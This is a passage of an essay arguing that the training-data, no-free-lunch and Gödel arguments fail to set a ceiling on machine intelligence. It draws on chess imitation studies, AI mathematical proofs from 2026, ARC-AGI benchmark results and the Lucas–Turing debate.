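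A model can surpass the people who produced its data by averaging out their errors, combining knowledge that none of them has alone, searching with a verifier, or gaining new experience.

Averaging needs only some arithmetic. Three judges who each decide correctly 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another, reach a correct majority with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3(0.7^2)(0.3) = 0.784.$$

A majority of eleven such judges is right 92 per cent of the time. If the judges all make the same mistakes, though, the majority is no better than any one of them. If independent judges are each right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35 per cent of the time.

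Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model could gain in this way from the people it imitates. They first proved that the ceiling argument holds for plain imitation. If the answers come from experts chosen at random with equal probability, and a model reproduces their combined behaviour exactly, its average score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

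A model trained on players' moves can outperform those players by not imitating them faithfully. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely options, and at temperatures near zero it almost always picks the likeliest. Suppose that players find the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise make one of several blunders, each less common than the best move. A faithful imitator also finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, but a model that always plays the likeliest move finds it every time, because it is in effect taking a vote among the players.

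Zhang and colleagues trained three models on games from the online chess site Lichess, using players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models saw only the moves and results, not the board or the rules, and lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature close to zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at about 1500. For the 1000 model, this is a gain of about 500 points, and a player with that advantage would expect to score over 90 per cent against the best players in its training data. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the vote removed occasional blunders.

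The 1500 model did not exceed its training data. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of its training games. They suggested that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes them. They also warned that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert. Averaging also has a fairly low ceiling, because voting preserves any misunderstanding that everyone shares.

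A model can go further by combining what different experts know. In another proof, Zhang and colleagues considered experts who each answer perfectly in one area and guess at random in the others. A model trained on all of them, and sampled at a low enough temperature, outperforms every one of them on questions drawn from several areas. Combining knowledge can also lead to conclusions that nobody has written down. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, while another reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave his idea some support. He made the connection by reading published papers, and a language model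 can read far more of them than a person can.

Search with a verifier can produce answers that were not in the training data, even in scattered pieces. Suppose a model's attempts at a problem succeed only once in a thousand tries. After 5,000 independent tries, it has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success, which a verifier can identify. Developers can then train the model on its own successful attempts, which raises the chance of success per try and brings harder problems within reach.

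AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind described in 2017, learned the board game Go in this way, with no human games in its training data. It was given the rules and began by playing random moves against itself. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search used those estimates to look ahead and choose a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the search's choices and the games' results, which improved later searches. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

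A model needs new experience when it can neither find the answer in its training texts nor calculate it. Running an experiment gives the model information about the world that did not come through those texts, so the condition of the data-processing inequality no longer holds. How much this helps depends on how quickly experiments produce results. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, points out that cancer research needs experiments on living systems that take years, and that intelligence might improve the choice of experiments without removing the wait.

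### The new mathematics of 2026

If models can't surpass the people whose writing they learned from, they should never prove a statement that mathematicians have long tried and failed to prove. Open problems make a good test because the literature shows that nobody has published an answer for the model to copy.

The prediction failed repeatedly in 2026. In May, as Williams recounts, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results that an unreleased model had found using about $2,000 of computation in total. The model then wrote each argument in Lean, and people used it to prepare the manuscripts. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question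 about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, in what Mukunda says was 88 hours.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes these as progress on 372 problems, so some are partial results. The model therefore made publishable progress on about 9 per cent of the problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors. That is a low rate, but the true error rate could be higher, since nobody can check hundreds of papers in a day. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can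 check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

Those failures matter for estimating how strong the model is, but they don't support the claim that a model can never surpass its sources, because a single success refutes that claim. In the same month, AI systems also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

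One October result was a proof of a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line, while the weakened form is only that they stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the strip known to contain them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked the proof, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". Here, at least, mathematicians learned something from the argument as well as from the fact that it was correct.

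The proof of the full hypothesis in November is a less clear test of what a machine can do alone, because an expert was in charge. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude, asked to attack the hypothesis, failed but produced a different result about the same function. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Alpöge about the successful attempt. He wrote that he had chosen the line of attack, combining two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and had found the right situation in which to try it. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

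Alpöge gave one example of what Claude contributed. Sergei Stepanov's proof for a related problem about polynomials relies on a function that is zero many times over at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another kind. For a sum over the primes up to $X$, the chain would have about $\sqrt{X}$ links. Alpöge expected this one-line suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

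In March, before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao told an interviewer that people value problems like this one because they are fairly sure a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. Williams quotes his remarks. The proof seems to rely heavily on new connections. Torres reports a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, more than one person could easily keep in mind. So the proof may largely combine existing knowledge, with Lean as the verifier. Still, no person had managed it since 1859, and Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

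The only known unpublished human work that might have been the source of the model's proof is a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had shown his work to other mathematicians months earlier. Mowshowitz describes it as a distinct approach that is, by Masullo's own account, far from ready. Even if the draft had leaked to the model, an incomplete argument that takes a different route wouldn't explain how the model produced a finished proof.

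### A disputed discovery in biology

The same question is much harder to answer about a finding that Anthropic announced in September 2026. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). The team had shared that work with Claude.

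Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic had suggested. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026), Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them.

Nobody outside the company can settle this by examining the enzyme system. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but no similar check reveals whether a finding is new or who steered the agents towards it. The agents matched a team of specialists in less than a day if the two groups worked independently, but the result is no evidence that the machine surpassed anyone if information leaked or people pointed the agents in the right direction. In early October the enzyme system's function was still unknown, so its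 importance was also unclear. The finding shouldn't count for either side unless Anthropic releases a fuller record of the search.

### What a defender can still say

A defender can accept all the mathematics and reply that people supplied the problems and the verifier, which is true. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis, and people wrote Lean and its mathematical library. The library already contained the formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had carefully vetted, as the Lean and Mathlib communities explain. They used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's files prove exactly that statement.

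But setting a problem and recognising a solution don't require the ability to solve it. Everyone who multiplied Cole's two factors could see that he was right, though none of them had found the factors. The reply would also count against most human mathematicians, who work on problems that others posed and rely on referees to catch their mistakes. It therefore gives no good reason to think that machines can't surpass people at solving problems.

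A stronger argument for a ceiling is that success depends on having a verifier. Mukunda observes that AI has transformed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which all offer plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. He thinks that writing lacks these, and that people apply intelligence first where feedback is best, so intelligence is worth less on the problems that remain. Williams suggests that models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The pattern is real, but it describes where machines have improved fastest so far. To establish a ceiling, someone would have to show that no machine can learn good judgement where feedback is slow or disputed, even though people learn some from the same slow feedback.

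Another reply is that the machine only extended human ideas. Anthropic said of the August result that models can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas in surprising ways, and Alpöge called his argument a descendant of Stepanov's. But Stepanov also built on earlier work, and nobody concludes that he couldn't go beyond it. A defender who credits everything a machine produces to the people it learned from is no longer predicting that the machine will fail at anything, so the verdict on the objection becomes "makes no prediction".

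A defender can fairly credit part of the Riemann proof to Alpöge's guidance, but that doesn't explain the October manuscripts, most of which had no such guidance.

The training-data argument is true only of a narrower class of machines than its defenders claim. Zhang and colleagues proved that it holds for a model that faithfully reproduces the range of behaviour in its data and does nothing else. Defenders apply it to any system that has learned from human text, including systems that search, check their work and learn from the results.

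People still mostly choose which problems are worth solving. Models did poorly at the most similar task METR has tested, designing new evaluations of AI, so someone defending a ceiling could reasonably predict that models will stay below experts at choosing problems. No one has tested whether this is a ceiling, but it wouldn't be hard to do. Experts and models could each propose research questions in the same field of mathematics, and five years later, mathematicians who didn't know which were which could judge how much had come of them.

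## The no-free-lunch theorems and general intelligence

The no-free-lunch theorems concern how well a machine can guess, on average, about cases it hasn't seen. Some writers have concluded from them that general intelligence, human or artificial, is impossible.

The computer scientist David Wolpert published the best-known version for learning in 1996, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. A learner sees the right outputs for some inputs, which make up its training set, and predicts the outputs for the others. Its off-training-set error is the share of those predictions that are wrong. Suppose there are two possible outputs. Take every function $f$ that assigns one of them to each input, and give all $N$ functions equal weight. If $E_A(f)$ is learner $A$'s expected error on $f$, then for any two learners $A$ and $B$

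$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_f E_A(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_f E_B(f)=\frac{1}{2}.$$

Averaged over all possible problems, every learner, even a perverse one, does exactly as well as someone tossing a coin. Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means holding back part of the data and picking the method that predicts it best. On the same average, picking the method that predicts it worst would work equally well.

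The theorem assumes that each prediction is scored only as right or wrong. Wolpert noted in a working paper that some learners beat others under other scoring rules, such as squared error. If the outputs 0 and 1 are equally likely, always answering ½ gives a squared error of ¼ on every prediction, while answering 0 or 1 gives an average squared error of ½.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, where the task is to find an input with a high or low value by trying inputs one at a time. For any two search methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

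$$\sum_f P(d_m\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(d_m\mid f,m,a_2),$$

where $d_m$ is the list of values found in the first $m$ tries. The sum runs over every function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values. Only new inputs count as tries, and computing time doesn't count at all. Over all functions, a method that always moves towards higher values finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that always moves towards lower values.

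### Three inputs and eight functions

With three inputs and outputs of 0 or 1, there are $2^3=8$ functions, which we can write as 000, 001 and so on up to 111. Suppose a learner has seen the first two outputs and both were 0. Only 000 and 001 are still possible, and they are equally likely, so any prediction of the third output is right half the time. The same is true whichever two outputs the learner has seen. A cleverer learner would do no better, because the outputs it has seen carry no information about the one it hasn't.

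Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use the same eight cases to describe someone who predicts each morning, for three days, whether breakfast will be tasty. There are 128 possible rules for predicting from past breakfasts. Each rule makes no errors in one case, one error in three cases, two errors in three cases and three errors in one case.

The tie breaks if simple functions are more likely than complicated ones. For example, we can roughly measure a function's complexity by counting how often its output changes from one input to the next, and halve its probability for each change.

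| Functions | Changes | Equal weights | Simple functions favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 111 | 0 | 1/8 each | 2/9 each |
| 001, 011, 100, 110 | 1 | 1/8 each | 1/9 each |
| 010, 101 | 2 | 1/8 each | 1/18 each |

After the outputs 0 and 0, the function 000 is now twice as likely as 001. A learner that predicts the third output will match the second is right two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third for a learner that predicts a change. Search improves as well. If the first input gives 0 and the aim is to find a 1, the third input has a 4/9 chance of giving it and the second only 1/3, so it is better to try the more distant input first.

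A learner's inductive bias is its built-in preference for some patterns over others that fit the same data. No bias helps under equal weights, but a bias towards repetition helps under the second set.

### From the theorems to a ceiling

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines would design ever better machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet wrote that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He said that we know this from the no-free-lunch theorem, since no method can beat chance across all possible problems. He inferred that intelligence makes sense only relative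 to a specific problem, so that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human. (His essay also has a separate argument about environment and culture.)

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel reached a stronger conclusion the same year, in an essay he later republished on The Intrinsic Perspective. He granted that the theorems treat every possible problem alike, however unlikely it is to exist, so he based his case on a broader "No Free Lunch principle" instead of the mathematics. According to this principle, adapting a brain or a network to one task handicaps it at others. He supported it mainly by analogy with an organism fitter than every existing species in that species' own environment. Such an organism can be defined but could not exist, because it would have to withstand more heat than bacteria from deep-sea vents and also hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thought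 the same of superintelligence, and he expected specialists to keep outcompeting generalists.

Chollet's argument depends on the unstated premise that the world's problems are spread evenly over all possible functions. Without it, a theorem about the average over all those functions doesn't establish a ceiling on how well real machines can do on the problems they will actually meet.

All search methods can also perform equally well on average when some functions are more likely than others. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for the case where every function in a set is equally likely and no others can occur. All methods tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that whenever it contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling that function's outputs among the inputs.

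The set {001, 010, 100} is closed under permutation. It describes a prize hidden in one of three boxes, and any order of opening them is as good as any other. The set {001, 011, 111} is not closed, and a searcher who wants a 1 should start with the third input. Of the 255 non-empty sets of the eight functions, only 15 are closed under permutation. With four inputs, only 31 of 65,535 are. Igel and Toussaint conclude that classes of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation. To be closed, a class of maps would have to include every map made by cutting a real one into tiny squares and shuffling them.

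### What the argument would do to people

The argument proves too much, because it applies equally to humans. The calculation for three inputs doesn't depend on how the learner makes its guess. If the world's problems were spread evenly over all functions, someone who had seen ten thousand sunrises would have no reason to expect another, and science would predict no better than a coin toss. A reader replied to Hoel that the theorems don't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems.

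When the unseen output is independent of everything anyone has seen, a person's hunch is right half the time, just like a machine's prediction. So a defender couldn't separate people from machines by citing Sterkenburg and Grünwald's remark that the theorems cover only formal rules for getting from data to conclusions, even if everyday human reasoning doesn't follow such rules.

Chollet's better answer is that humans are specialised too. This is consistent, but it no longer supports a hard ceiling, because if human intelligence is specialised, a specialised machine could surpass it at everything people do. Yudkowsky points out that the human specialism is broad enough for people to have walked on the Moon, where no human ancestor ever lived. They could do this because the Moon has the same physics as the Earth, and learning from past experience works there too.

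### Some learners are more general than others

Yudkowsky's main reply compares ways of predicting a series of coin flips when nobody knows whether the coin is fair. Someone who thinks that every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely will still put the chance of another head at 50 per cent after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible bias of the coin as equally likely at the start, gives instead

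$$P(\text{heads next})=\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

after $M$ heads and $N$ tails. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of one in six.

This flexibility has only a small disadvantage. Suppose we use each rule's forecasts to compress a record of 1,000 flips. Treating all sequences as equally likely always takes 1,000 binary digits. Laplace's rule takes about 1,005 digits if the record has 500 heads, and about 846 if it has 730, a saving of about 150.

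Yudkowsky uses such cases to rank learners roughly by generality. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance suits only a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule suits a coin with any fixed bias but can't detect that heads and tails are alternating. A person can detect this and more complicated cycles. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no real computer could run, is the most general and learns any pattern that a short program can produce. None of these learners does much worse than chance on truly random flips, so a more general learner loses little accuracy in a world that contains patterns.

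### Real data have short descriptions

How strongly the real world favours simple patterns is an empirical question. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measured the simplicity of data $x$ by its Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs $x$. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself.

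Counting programs shows how rare simple data would be if all data were equally likely. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ binary digits but fewer than $2^{n-k+1}$ programs of at most $n-k$ digits, so

$$P\big(K(x)\le n-k\big)\le 2^{1-k}.$$

Fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 digits. Nobody can compute $K(x)$, the length of the shortest description of $x$, exactly in general, but anyone who finds a description of $x$ has shown that $K(x)$ is at most the length of that description.

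Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in datasets. If a network predicts labels better than chance, a record of the network plus corrections for its mistakes can be shorter than a list of the labels. They compressed the labels of standard image collections, and of most of the tables they tried, far more than chance would allow, so those labels can't be typical of the uniform distribution the theorem assumes. They also took tables with no spatial structure, including data on airline delays and clicks, and rearranged them as images. Networks designed for vision still learned from them, so a bias that suits photographs evidently suits some very different problems too. The language model GPT-3 gave simple number sequences a higher probability than complicated ones, and so did even untrained language models.

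Wolpert objects to this kind of reply in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). He agrees that the theorems don't recommend weighting all functions equally, but argues that showing the weighting to be unequal doesn't justify any particular method. If we average over all possible weightings of the functions, instead of over the functions, all methods again perform equally well. Anyone who favours low complexity has therefore assumed something about the world without proving it.

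Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that treating all weightings alike repeats the assumption one level up, because we have no more reason to do that than to treat all functions alike. In any case, Wolpert asks what we can prove about a method before knowing anything about the world. A ceiling argument depends on a claim about how machines will perform, and if we can't prove in advance that a method will work, that isn't evidence that it will fail. Wolpert has always accepted that some methods do better than others in practice.

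The verdict on the argument from the theorems is therefore "refuted". The theorems are correct, but the argument also relies on an unstated premise that is false. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that citing the theorems to claim anything useful about the limits of AI is "not a promising sign".

### Who supplies the bias?

Without the even spread, a weaker theorem remains. For any fixed rule that turns data into predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take this to mean that every such rule needs an inductive bias, and that none is best in every situation. The theorem has the form "every machine fails on some question", which doesn't imply that there is a question on which every machine fails.

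They also observe that many standard methods aren't fixed rules of this kind. Someone who fits a line to points on a graph supplies both the points and a bias, which is the decision to consider only straight lines. Given enough data, the method reliably finds nearly the best straight line, but even the best one may be poor if the truth is a curve. The guarantee is relative to that bias. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) draws the same conclusion, that a method can be justified relative to a set of hypotheses but no set has an absolute justification.

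A defender might turn this into a new ceiling argument: people supply the bias, so machines depend on human insight for each new kind of problem. But evolution gave people their biases without any insight, and a machine can choose among biases by testing them. Goldblum and colleagues examined how much that choice costs. In a standard bound that they quote, if someone picks the best of $k$ methods by their error on $n$ held-back examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error exceeds the measured one by at most

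$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 held-back examples and 99 per cent confidence, a machine loses at most 2.4 percentage points of accuracy when choosing among a thousand methods, and at most 3.0 when choosing among a million. It can therefore try many biases without losing much accuracy, provided one of them suits the problem and it has enough computing power.

### Competence relative to a distribution

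The strongest claim that survives is that competence is always relative to a distribution, meaning how likely each case of a task is to occur. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) develops this claim for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its framework, calling a system generally intelligent is incomplete without specifying a set of tasks, their distribution, a way of scoring performance, and limits on resources such as time and memory. One requirement, breadth, is that the system must reach a given score on all but a small permitted share of the tasks it meets.

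Changing the distribution of tasks can then change whether the same system qualifies. Suppose the permitted share of failures is 5 per cent and a system fails 1 per cent of its tasks. If the distribution changes so that the tasks it fails make up 6 per cent of the total, it no longer qualifies. Majumdar writes that arbitrarily small changes can have this effect, but the proof covers only changes larger than the permitted share of failures. In the example, a change that moves less than 4 per cent of the probability can't disqualify the system.

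In another theorem, Majumdar shows that a system's average score under the least favourable distribution over a finite set of tasks equals its score on its worst task, because that distribution consists of the worst task alone. A system that scores 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 on three tasks therefore averages at least 0.95 on any mixture of them. The theorem doesn't limit how high those scores can go. It also applies to people. For example, someone who can't read Basque will fail a test made up entirely of Basque texts.

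Majumdar says the framework is not an argument against progress in AI, and it doesn't imply a ceiling. Competence is relative to a distribution, but this claim is too weak to matter as a limit. It is still useful for reading benchmarks, because a high score is evidence only about tasks like the ones in the test.

### Have capable systems stayed narrow?

Hoel's principle can be true even though the argument from the theorems fails, and unlike that argument, it led to a prediction. He wrote that no single network would do everything on a list that included playing perfect Go, telling a funny story, bluffing at poker, factoring immense numbers quickly and planning world domination. As evidence, he cited the difficulty of getting a network trained on one task to do another, and work by Julian Togelius and colleagues in which no simple game-playing program did well across a whole selection of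 computer games.

By 2026, a single model could do very different tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines, and beat the video game Pokémon FireRed. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, can finish week-long software tasks, according to METR's measurements, and is also very good at unfamiliar puzzles.

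The best-known tests that use unfamiliar puzzles are Chollet's own. He introduced the first, ARC-AGI, in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, discover the goal, work out how the game responds, and plan.

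The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, measured human performance on the third one with about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles. People can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck and so makes the baseline harder to beat. ARC Prize's *Results* gives these scores, in per cent, for some of the models released in 2026:

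| Released | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

Small, cheap systems have improved as well. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the foundation's yearly contest on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026.

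Scores on the third test depend heavily on what a model can remember, so some of the models' apparent narrowness was due to forgetting. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other set-up uses the developer's own software, which lets the model also keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the model's best score at 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in the other. OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning.

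With its earlier reasoning available, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected this measure to keep distinguishing people from machines. It now accepts that GPT-6 Astra has passed human parity, though it doesn't call the model an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real problems lack.

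If getting better at one task made a system worse at others, models that lead on one ARC test should tend to fall behind on another. In the foundation's table, every model that scored above 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 also scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and above 91 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. But the three tests are similar, so these results are weak evidence about trade-offs between less related tasks, such as puzzles and poker. Some systems in the table also had uneven results. Inkling 2 Small, for example, did well on both grid tests but almost completely failed the games in ARC-AGI-3.

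AI systems have a weaker record on open-ended work. R&D World describes an experiment in which AI agents spent six days and up to $3,000 on research projects of their own. They reviewed literature, wrote code and ran experiments competently, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and their papers earned scores of "reject" or "strong reject". Hoel could fairly cite this as evidence that success at puzzles doesn't guarantee success at research. But it isn't evidence of a trade-off, because the agents might have done just as badly at research if they had been worse at puzzles.

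Hoel revised his forecast in an afterword to the essay. He accepts that single agents now do well at many tasks without switching between separate modules, and he expects AI of roughly human generality in his lifetime, but he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. His analogy with organisms is weak here, because an animal has to carry its whole body everywhere, whereas a computer can store a thousand specialist programs and run only the one it needs. This takes storage and some effort to choose the right program, but adding a chess program doesn't make the translation program worse.

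Every machine has finite resources, so it must eventually face trade-offs. But getting better at one task forces a system to get worse at another only if it already uses its resources as well as possible, and Hoel gives no reason to think that humans are anywhere near that point. His principle is true, but it rules out only a machine that is perfect at everything, not one that is far better than people at nearly everything they do.

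## Gödel, the halting problem and unavoidable errors

The no-free-lunch theorems concern averages over all problems, but two theorems from the 1930s identify particular questions that a given machine can't answer correctly. Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic can prove every true statement of arithmetic. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check any proof, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

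Turing's result follows from a diagonal argument. The argument starts with a table that has a row for every program and a column for every program's text, used as input.

| | Text of P1 | Text of P2 | Text of P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | stops | runs forever | stops |
| P2 | stops | stops | runs forever |
| P3 | runs forever | stops | runs forever |

Suppose a program H could fill in every cell correctly. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to find out what that program does with its own text, and does the opposite. In this table, D runs forever on the first two texts and stops on the third, so it differs from each row at the diagonal cell. But D is a program too, so it must have its own row, and given its own text it would have to do the opposite of what it does. That is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

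A similar argument proves Gödel's theorem. For a formal system $S$, let $D_S$ be a program that searches all the proofs in $S$ for a proof that $D_S$ never stops, and stops if it finds one. Programs can work with their own text, so $D_S$ can be defined in terms of itself. If such a proof existed, $D_S$ would find it and stop. The steps of that run would amount to a proof in $S$ that $D_S$ stops, so $S$ would also prove the opposite and be inconsistent. So if $S$ is consistent, $D_S$ searches forever, and "$D_S$ never stops" is a true statement that $S$ can't prove, called a Gödel sentence of $S$.

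Someone who doesn't know whether $S$ is consistent can conclude only that *if* it is, $D_S$ never stops. That conditional statement has a proof in $S$ as well.

### Lucas's argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, concluded from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines. His argument has these premises, the last three of which are missing from the short version that people usually repeat:

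- P1. The arithmetical statements that a machine can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
- P2. If that system is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, the machine can't produce its Gödel sentence.
- P3. A person can see that the Gödel sentence is true.
- P4 (hidden). Human mathematicians are consistent.
- P5 (hidden). They can know that they are, and can tell whether the machine's system is consistent.
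- P6 (hidden). The machine must never err.

Lucas defended the fourth premise and much of the fifth. He granted that people contradict themselves, but compared this to a machine's occasional malfunctions. In an inconsistent formal system every statement can be proved, whereas a person who notices a contradiction withdraws one of the conflicting claims. He thought people could know through informal arguments that they were consistent, because Gödel ruled out only a proof inside the system. People could also, in a sense, decide to be consistent by resolving to remove any contradiction they found.

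But someone can resolve to remove contradictions without knowing whether there are any. Lucas mentioned naive set theory, which had seemed like common sense until a contradiction turned up. Even if he were confident of his own consistency, he couldn't infer anything from that about someone else's machine. If the machine is as complicated as a brain, its formal system will be too, and nobody could tell by inspection whether that system is consistent. Lucas would then have only the conditional statement, which the machine can also prove.

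The argument also has a problem when applied to a person instead of a machine. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas is consistent, he can't assert it, which makes it true. Everyone else can say that it's true, but nobody would infer from this that they are all more intelligent than Lucas.

Turing had already observed in 1950 that a person who beats one machine in this way has beaten only that machine. Lucas agreed that a new machine could have the missing sentence as an axiom, like the descendants in Myhill's construction, but pointed out that it would have its own Gödel sentence. He described a game in which his opponent proposes a machine and he finds its Gödel sentence. One such sentence was enough for him, because he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior.

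With that answer, the argument no longer sets an interesting ceiling on machine intelligence. Lucas accepted that machines might outdo human minds in nearly every respect, and he called the question they cannot answer niggling. He also considered a machine so complex that it answered the Gödel question correctly, and decided that it would not be a machine "within the meaning of the act". On that definition, no computer's success could count against his argument.

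### Machines that are allowed to make mistakes

Turing's other reply concerned mistakes. In a 1947 lecture, quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Under his theorem, a machine must either answer its critical question wrongly or not answer it at all. Turing wrote that people give wrong answers too often to be very pleased when a machine does, and that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He distinguished errors of functioning, which come from faulty parts, from errors of conclusion, which a machine in perfect order can make if, for example, it generalises from experience.

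A simple machine that can revise its answers eventually gets every program right, including $D_S$ for any consistent $S$. When given a program, it immediately answers "never stops" and starts running the program. If the program stops, the machine changes its answer to "stops", so it changes each answer at most once. This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because the machine's output never shows which of its "never stops" answers are final.

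Lucas argued that a fallible machine which corrects itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem, because it follows definite rules. The machine just described does follow definite rules, but the theorem applies to statements that a program can list one by one without ever withdrawing any, and no program can list this machine's final answers that way. So Lucas was comparing mathematicians, who do withdraw claims, with a machine that is not allowed to.

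### Penrose on what mathematicians can know

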